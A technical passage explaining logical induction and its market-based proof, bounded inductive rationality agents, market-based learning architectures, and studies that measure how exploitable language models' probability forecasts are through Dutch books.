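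The opponent who controls the weather beats any deterministic forecaster in the same way, and the forecaster escapes by randomising. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the prices deterministic and restrict the traders instead, requiring the number of shares a trader buys to be a continuous function of the prices. A continuous strategy that buys χ at 49 cents and sells it at 51 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see prices only to a finite precision. To enforce continuity, the framework has traders write their strategies as formulas that use only prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that can't divide by zero.

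Continuity wouldn't help if a trader could work out the day's price in advance. It could then decide whether to buy or sell before writing its strategy, and place a fixed order, which is continuous because it doesn't react to prices at all. There is a sentence like χ for each day, so the trader could bet on one of them, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then bet on another. It would risk at most 50 cents at a time and gain at least 50 cents on every bet. Since traders run in polynomial time, a market that satisfies the criterion must take longer than that to compute its prices for these sentences.

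### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. Their algorithm has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for the day and finds prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. It relies on a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price + number of shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices,

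where a sale counts as a negative purchase, and any result above 1 or below 0 becomes 1 or 0. It is odd to add shares to dollars, but the rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. Because strategies are continuous, the rule is continuous too. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

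At those prices the trader can't profit in any world. If it buys shares of a sentence, the price must be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it, and a share that costs $1 can't gain value. Similarly, the trader sells only at a price of zero. Suppose a trader buys 0.6 − x shares of a single sentence when the price is x dollars. At 20 cents it would buy 0.4 shares, so the rule moves the price to 60 cents, where the trader buys nothing and the price stays. If a trader buys one share at any price, the rule moves the price to $1.

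Exact prices of this kind may not be fractions, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one close enough. On day n, it accepts prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The gains over all days total at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. Like Svozil's bad market, MarketMaker uses the trader's own program to set the prices, but it only has to limit the trader's gains, not cause a loss.

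These prices protect the market from one trader, but the criterion requires protection from infinitely many. The traders can be merged into one if their losses are limited. Without a limit, one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains. Budgeter therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If the trader has already lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time, it may not trade again. Otherwise, Budgeter scales down the day's trade just enough that the trader can't exceed its budget in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 is already $6 down in some plausible world, and today's trade would lose another $8 there. It has $4 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the trade, or cuts it further if the trader would still exceed its budget in another plausible world.

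Budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses would never reach its budget. Every trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so it still exploits the market if its budget is large enough.

TradingFirm merges the traders, so it needs a list of every efficient one. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial instead. On day n, it runs each program for the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. TradingFirm includes trader number k only from day k onward, so it runs only finitely many programs on any given day.

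Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader will need, so the firm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). In symbols, the firm's trade on day n is

Fₙ = Σ (1/2^(k+b)) × (trade on day n of trader k with budget b),

where the sum runs over all k and b. A program can calculate this infinite sum, because beyond a certain size the budgets make no difference to the day's trades.

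The weights limit how much the copies can lose between them. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars before weighting, and adding up b/2^(k+b) over all k and b gives $2. So if one copy is worth V dollars in some plausible world, the firm is worth at least

V/2^(k+b) − 2

dollars there. If V can grow without limit, so can the firm's net worth, and the firm's losses never exceed $2. Therefore, if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

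On each day n of the full algorithm, TradingFirm computes its combined strategy from all past prices, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. TradingFirm can therefore never gain more than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

A trader can improve the prices without having opinions about mathematics. One trader might only compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. It could profit from any gap without understanding either sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that combine the predictions of many experts, because those experts have to predict something about the world.

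### Computable but impractical

Each step of the algorithm takes a finite time, but the method relies on brute force. To apply the budgets, it has to check every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences that have been traded, and a hundred sentences have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. MarketMaker tries possible price lists one by one until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

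The proof also allows enormous losses before the guarantee takes effect. Since the firm never gains more than $1, V is at most 3 × 2^(k+b) by the last formula. A trader that is third on the list and never loses as much as $5 can make at most $768 after it joins. For a trader in hundredth place that needs a budget of $10, the limit is about 4 × 10³³ dollars. A simple and useful strategy could easily be much further down the list than hundredth place.

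Faster algorithms might exist, but no program can calculate a limit on how long a logical inductor over arithmetic will take to learn each theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Another program could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price after the calculated days. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, the criterion implies that its price would settle below $1, so for a small enough margin, the check would eventually find the price outside the margin after the calculated day. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

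Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit useless to finite reasoners, because nobody can tell at any stage how far the current approximation is from the limit. The same objection applies to the limits of a logical inductor's prices, so the criterion's value depends largely on what it implies about prices before they converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, but machine learning now commonly uses the general idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a market with a narrow subject, very fast traders and only roughly stable prices might also work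 well in practice, though they didn't test one.

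## What logical induction guarantees and what it leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues usually prove that a logical inductor's prices have some good property by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked it. The same few trading strategies yield many results, but almost all of them concern what happens eventually, and they don't address how to act.

### Coherence in the limit

Prices settle at values that obey the laws of probability. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as in the "1+1=2" example.

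If the limiting prices violated additivity for two incompatible sentences, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and the deductive process had shown that the sentences can't both be true. It could then repeat the earlier Dutch book every day.

If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price can't fall to zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. Together, the shares would cost at most $1. If the price kept falling towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of them, and in some plausible world each would be worth $1.

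The main attraction of logical induction is that some of its prices become accurate long before the proofs are found. Good behaviour in the limit is not very impressive by itself. A program can get every theorem right eventually by pricing all sentences at zero and raising each one to $1 when its proof is found. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with fully coherent limits in 2012.

### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

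Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although their proofs are very long. Provability induction is the result that the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For example, the price of φₙ on day n is more than 5 cents below $1 for only finitely many n, and the same holds for any other margin.

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms can't prove that it does so for every input. For each n, the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down. Running the program on n would prove the sentence, but that might take far longer than n days. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

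The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approach a total of $1, even if nobody can tell which of the three is true. If the total kept falling short, a trader could profit by buying all three.

The trader behind provability induction buys a share in φₙ on day n if it costs less than 95 cents, then buys nothing more until the deductive process has confirmed φₙ. It never has more than $1 at risk and gains at least 5 cents on every share, so it exploits any market that underprices these theorems infinitely often. Checking whether a proof has arrived could take too long for an efficient trader, so on each day n the trader spends only about n steps on each check and treats the bet as open until a check succeeds. This delays confirmation, but a check always succeeds eventually.

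### Late digits of π

Provability induction doesn't apply to claims like "this digit of π is a 7", because only some of them are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of such claims about digits too far along to compute in time. They call it pseudorandom with frequency 10% if a tenth of the claims are true and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite part of the list with a different share of true claims. For any such list that a program can generate quickly, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents.

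If prices kept dropping to 7 cents, a trader could buy at those moments. About a tenth of its shares would pay $1, so it would gain 3 cents a share on average. If prices kept rising to 13 cents, it would sell instead. As before, it would limit its risk by never having more than about one share awaiting a result. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 100%.

The strictest Dutch book argument ruled out these 10-cent prices, but an efficient trader can't exploit them, because it can't identify which digits are 7s.

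Logical induction guarantees only a weak form of calibration. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group has its own unpredictable digit of π that decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the prices look too low. If the next group is false, they will look too high. Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only that the fraction of sentences so far that are true keeps returning close to the price, and that if this fraction converges, it converges to the price. They get a stronger result when the answer to each question arrives before the market has to price the next one.

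### Trust in later prices

Arithmetic can describe the market's own program, so some sentences are about the market's future prices. Self-trust means, roughly, that the market's current prices make a sentence φ at least 95% likely, conditional on φ's later price being at least 95 cents.

A trader could profit if self-trust failed. Let bet A pay $1 if φ is true and its later price is at least 95 cents, and let bet B pay $1 if the later price is at least 95 cents, whether or not φ is true. Self-trust requires A to cost at least 95% as much as B. Suppose B costs 50 cents and A costs only 40. The trader buys one share of A and sells 0.95 shares of B, which leaves it with 7.5 cents. If the later price is below 95 cents, neither bet pays. Otherwise, the trader sells a share of φ at the later price, which covers the 95 cents it owes on B. If φ is true, the trader owes $1 on the share of φ and receives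 $1 from A. If φ is false, both amounts are zero. The trader keeps the 7.5 cents in every case.

This trader would have to sell φ at exactly 95 cents but not at 94.99, and the rules forbid strategies that change so abruptly. The actual theorem therefore uses a threshold that phases in gradually, and it would be false with a sharp one. Suppose φ is the claim that its own later price will be below 95 cents. If that price is 95 cents or more, φ is false, so A can never pay. The market should then price A at about zero even if B has some value. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices of sentences like this approach 95 cents on the day in question, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 95 cents they will fall on.

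Self-trust resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which had absurd implications for the person who had swallowed the drug. Self-trust is much more reasonable for a logical inductor, whose prices normally change only because of further computation and new theorems.

### Guarantees without deadlines

None of these results gives a date by which the prices will be accurate. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2ⁿ, and the trader behind provability induction buys its first share on day 1. It waits for each theorem it bets on to be proved before buying another share, so its next purchases come no earlier than days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its sixth no earlier than day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. If this trader is third on the algorithm's list and has a budget of $2, it can make up to $96 under the formula in the previous section, which would take 1,920 purchases at a profit of 5 cents a share.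 Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit faster, so the prices might improve much sooner.

The criterion also allows any mistake that lasts for a finite time. If two markets' prices differ on only finitely many days, either both markets satisfy the criterion or neither does. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this closure theorem with the example that a logical inductor remains one if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to zero.

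A trader can make only a finite gain from the ruined prices on day 23, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. One trader could buy a million shares for nothing that day and may end up with a million dollars, and another could buy a billion shares, but each buys a finite number. From day 24 onwards, traders face the original prices. A trader's later strategy might depend on the day 23 prices, but the same strategy would work against the original market if the trader's program stored the altered prices. So if any trader could exploit the altered market, another could exploit the original one.

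By the same argument, a reasoner could produce nonsense for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion, so watching a reasoner's prices for any length of time cannot show that it fails. The theorem about π also does not guarantee a sensible price for any particular digit, because it allows finitely many exceptions.

The algorithm in the previous section does more than the criterion requires, because it is built to limit each trader's total winnings from the start. Zero prices on day 23 could break those limits. A stricter definition could include the limits, but they are so loose that the definition would rarely rule out anything in practice.

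### What to think about and what to do

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution. They say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has an "abysmal" running time, and "is not a decision-making algorithm". They add that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has no obvious way to direct a logical inductor's computation toward it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a different program could allocate computing time, using a logical inductor to estimate which other facts are relevant.

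Choosing actions with a logical inductor is harder. Suppose an agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward according to the inductor, and the prices imply that crossing a certain bridge would be a disaster. The agent never crosses it, so bets on the result of crossing never pay out, and no trader can profit by correcting the prices. Scott Garrabrant raised a problem with such counterfactual claims in 2017. An agent could avoid the problem by sometimes acting at random, but Garrabrant didn't think a theory of rationality should require this.

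### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines good decisions without making claims about the rewards the agent would have received from options it didn't choose. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. For each problem, it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

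The adversary class consists of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. The class might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a given time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, the average of (estimate − reward) is at most zero.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

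Either condition alone is trivial to satisfy. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis's promised reward can exceed 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to aim for high rewards and to get them.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between a sure payment and a bet on a binary digit of π. In round t, the bet pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Assume also that the agent can't predict the digits, though Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof that distant digits are hard to guess.

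One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so this record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

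The estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when the payment is 0.6. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.55. Always betting or always taking the sure payment would earn only 0.5. The agent can reach 0.55 only by betting in almost all of the 0.4 rounds and taking the payment in almost all of the 0.6 rounds.

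The definition also works when the options depend on the agent's own program. Suppose the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew all logical truths, including its own choice, would always prefer the option it was not going to take. A BRIA learns to take the first option, because a hypothesis can recommend it with a promised reward of 0.5, and the option always pays that amount.

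Many theories of learning instead require an agent's average regret to shrink to zero, where regret is the difference between the best available reward and the reward received. In the last example, every deterministic agent has high regret. Minimising regret can also lead to the worse policy. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about predicted choices, the first option pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent picks it, and the second pays p/4 more.

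| Agent's policy | Reward | What the other option pays | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always the second option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Oesterheld and colleagues think it would be odd for a theory of rationality to recommend the second policy, which earns a third as much.

### An auction for the right to decide

A BRIA can be built as an auction, much as a logical inductor can be built as a market. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that bids 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis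 that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

A BRIA must take longer to compute than the hypotheses it covers, by a diagonal argument like the one about trading programs. Otherwise one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But the auction's running time need only exceed that of the slowest hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, whereas the algorithm for logical induction relies on brute force.

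Learning can still be very slow. In one example allowance scheme from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the tenth hypothesis receives only about 0.14 in total over the first million rounds. If a rival always bids 0.4, the tenth hypothesis can't outbid it until about round 10¹⁷, however good its advice is.

### Cooperation between such agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable in a game. If two BRIAs play the same game against each other in every round, each must get, in the long run, at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. Conversely, for any outcome, or mixture of outcomes, that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs will converge to play that is arbitrarily close to it.

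In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting, and each gets 2 if both cooperate. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate, although each cares only about its reward in the current round. Some standard learning methods always end in mutual defection.

In the proof, both agents always estimate 1.5 points and cooperate in most rounds. In the remaining rounds, they coordinate so that one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 points earns only 1 in each test, so its record falls by 2 points each time and the agent can keep rejecting it. Defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 3 points, but the agent never tests the hypothesis in those rounds. The definition allows this bias in testing, which here helps both players.

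However, the theorem doesn't predict cooperation. The same method can support a pair of agents that both defect in 90% of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, for an average of about 1.1 points each. As with programs that read each other's code, stability doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the theory. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so a BRIA could choose terribly for the first trillion rounds. They argue that no theory could determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. A BRIA ignores how its choice affects later decision problems, which rules out most kinds of planning. Its estimates also don't have to obey anything like the laws of probability, and it is an open question whether a modified definition could ensure that they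 do.

### Markets as learning algorithms

Later work has tried to turn these ideas into practical learning methods. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) cite both theories as evidence that markets are a good model of reasoners with limited computing power. They propose training AI systems as internal markets, an approach that goes back to John Holland's work on rule-based systems.

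In their simpler design, small programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner of that right, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. Suppose a task takes two steps and pays 1 at the end. The first program might buy the right for 0.3, complete the first step and sell the right for 0.7 to a second program, which finishes the task. The first program gains 0.4 and the second gains 0.3. Programs whose actions help later programs can therefore earn money even if they never collect a reward themselves. BRIAs lack this feature because they consider only the current round.

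A second design divides the state of the world into separate goods, so that each program has to value only the goods it uses. But this requires finding prices at which supply matches demand for all the goods at once, which is often computationally intractable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that a method for doing this exists and leave the details open. They also prove that a market of the first kind can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network, but they give money only to programs that already have the network's settings, so the proof doesn't show that trading would find those settings.

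## Dutch books against language models

A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader over an endless series of days. Testing a language model is simpler, because a tester can collect a finite list of its stated probabilities and calculate the best set of bets against them. The tester doesn't need to know the outcomes, so the method also works for events that are years away.

### Finding the most profitable bets

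*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed this calculation as a way to evaluate and train models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) then applied it to 15 models. One example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns.

| Event | Model's probability | Bookmaker's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | buys one third of a unit |
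| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | buys one third of a unit |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | sells one third of a unit |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so the payouts always cancel. The bookmaker pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.2722 for the third, and so keeps about 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

With more events, the best bets are harder to spot. Suppose the model gives event i a probability of pᵢ, and the bookmaker buys bᵢ units of it, where a negative number means a sale. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The largest guaranteed profit is the largest number t for which some stakes satisfy

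Σ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where both sums run over the events. The second condition caps the total stake, because the profit would otherwise have no limit. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Its solution is the model's exploitability by bookmakers who bet at most one unit on these events.

The same number measures how far the model's probabilities are from coherent. If an opponent picks the outcome at random, using probabilities the bookmaker knows, the bookmaker's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where the model's probability differs most from the opponent's, and the average profit is that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities that make the largest difference as small as possible. By von Neumann's theorem, the bookmaker can guarantee the same profit without seeing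 the opponent's choice. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

A profit of zero means the answers are coherent, but only for the events the tester asked about. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

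### How exploitable the models were

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a fresh conversation, as if it came from a different user. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

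GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the least exploitable, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the most exploitable, at 0.199. Rounding can't explain even the smaller figure, since answers to four decimal places allow a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation doesn't explain much of it either, because GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times.

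The researchers then added a short note from the person asking for the forecast. Most of the seven notes they tried on GPT-OSS-120B made it significantly more exploitable, some by a factor of about ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Because the gut-feeling note accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its opposite, a model that moved both answers towards 70% would be easy to exploit.

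Relevant information could also increase exploitability. Exploitability rose when the prompt named the company, and rose further when it included a news headline. It fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose when the prompt told the model to count them itself and start from those frequencies. Including questions about two stocks' returns together also raised the average profit by 0.0024.

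When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its exploitability fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern with 30 sets of related questions about politics, technology and other current events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they could usually make a Dutch book against more than half of a model's answers. Within a single conversation, they could do so in 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of the 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists between conversations.

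Someone who relies on the models' combined answers can lose money even if no single model is irrational. One could still defend the models as Christensen defends a husband and wife who disagree about the odds, since neither spouse needs to be irrational. Kotawala (2026) gives an example in which four specialised components each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Their answers are 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. No single answer is incoherent, but a bookmaker could charge the system $2.50 for four bets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens, and pay out only $1. Kotawala tried giving the models retrieved information, telling them how the outcomes were related, and having another model combine the answers, but none of these worked.

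### Whether consistent models are more accurate

If being hard to exploit is a sign of competence, less exploitable models should also forecast more accurately. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

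Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested the connection on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their adversary trades with an automated market that starts at the model's probabilities. Moving a price from q to p earns the trader log(p/q) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest total that the trader can guarantee on a set of related questions. If a model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the metric is

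−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The arbitrage metric is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a profit the trader earns by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.06. The linear program gives 0.05 for both pairs because each sum differs from 1 by 0.1. Unlike the linear program, the arbitrage metric penalizes the same error more when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

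Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters against ten consistency rules and compared the violations with Brier scores on two sets of questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage metric, all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Arbitrage metric, conditional probability rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
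| Arbitrage metric, negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A second, statistical metric, all ten rules | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The overall arbitrage metric predicted accuracy only slightly better than exam results did, so much of the correlation may reflect that more capable models do better at everything. The conditional probability rule was a much better predictor. It requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B". Answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation rule but violates this one, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why it predicted accuracy better.

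Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship among their 15 newer models, whose rankings by exploitability and Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in exploitability. Some models were also trained on data from after the test period. A model that had memorized the stocks' movements would be both accurate and coherent, so memorization could account for some of the correlation.

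These comparisons don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate, although one kind of correction does guarantee a small improvement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues about replacing a list of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent list. The replacement reduces total squared error by at least the squared distance between the two lists, whatever the outcomes.

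*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates both the theorem and its limits. A model assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the candidate winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are incoherent because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the candidate loses, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405. But it raises the error of the first forecast from 0.16 to about 0.20, so anyone who cared only about the first question would have been better off with the incoherent forecasts.

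Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to make forecasts more consistent, using a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They took 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and generated related questions for each. Their own method trains a smaller model to revise the forecasts using GPT-5.1's explanations for them.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about totals |
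|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to explanations | −2.7% | −82% |

The two methods that achieved perfect consistency either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Removing the inconsistency penalty from the trained model's objective had no significant effect on its accuracy, but removing the explanations eliminated most of its improvement. Another version, which used ten explanations for the same question and none for related questions, improved the Brier score by 8.9%. The accuracy gain evidently came from combining more evidence, not from making the forecasts consistent.

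Paleka and colleagues had already seen something similar when they built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove the trader's profit on a chosen rule. The forecaster became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably on the others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested whether training a model to forecast better also makes its forecasts more consistent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions from news articles and rewarded it only for the quality of its forecasts. Its score on the arbitrage metric improved by 15% overall, but its violations of the negation rule got 46% worse.

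Consistency looks useful for comparing forecasters that were not trained to be consistent, but there is much less reason to think that enforcing it makes a forecaster better. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their metric could learn to score well on it without forecasting better.

### Traders limited to a few propositions

Dragonevskiy goes further than these researchers by defining understanding itself as resistance to exploitation. On this definition, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k logically related propositions can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. The propositions must be instances of rules from a chosen system of inference. If the model gives different prices for the same proposition when a tester rephrases the question, the trader can bet at each of those prices.

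Traders limited to two propositions can exploit a model that contradicts itself about a claim and its negation. Traders limited to three can also exploit a model that violates rules such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C". Traders limited to k propositions can use any strategy available under a smaller limit, so the largest guaranteed profit never falls as k increases.

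Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy are in a house with two rooms, and a model is certain that Ann and Bob are in different rooms, that Bob and Cy are, and that Ann and Cy are. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a trader who can bet on only two of them can't guarantee a profit. But the three can't all be true. Because the model is certain of each claim, it will pay a third of a unit for a bet that returns a third of a unit if the claim is true. A trader who sells it one such bet on each claim receives 1 unit and pays out at most two thirds.

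For a fixed k, checking a model on every set of k propositions takes polynomial time. With k = 3, a hundred propositions give 161,700 sets, and each needs only a small linear program. Checking full coherence is NP-hard, because it includes the satisfiability problem described earlier. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify.

Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some rung of the ladder. This doesn't follow, because being coherent can be much easier than checking coherence. A program could assume one arrangement of the facts and judge every compound statement by it. Its answers would be quick and perfectly coherent, but as dogmatic as the forecast that every stock will rise by 150%. The difficult part is being coherent while responding sensibly to evidence.

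Dragonevskiy acknowledges that "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books", and that the definition captures only the part of understanding that concerns inference. A model that answers 0.5 to everything can also meet the definition, so "understanding" seems too strong a name for this property alone.

### Training a model against the trader

Learning to predict text can make a model exploitable. Suppose half the writers in the training data claim that one mountain is higher than another, and the other half deny it. In the first group 80% write formally, and in the second 20% do. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader can then buy a $1 bet on the claim for 20 cents by asking informally and sell it back for 80 cents by asking formally. Dragonevskiy proves that more data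 or a larger model wouldn't remove this gap. The model's predictions are reasonable guesses about what a writer would say, but the style of a question isn't evidence about the height of a mountain.

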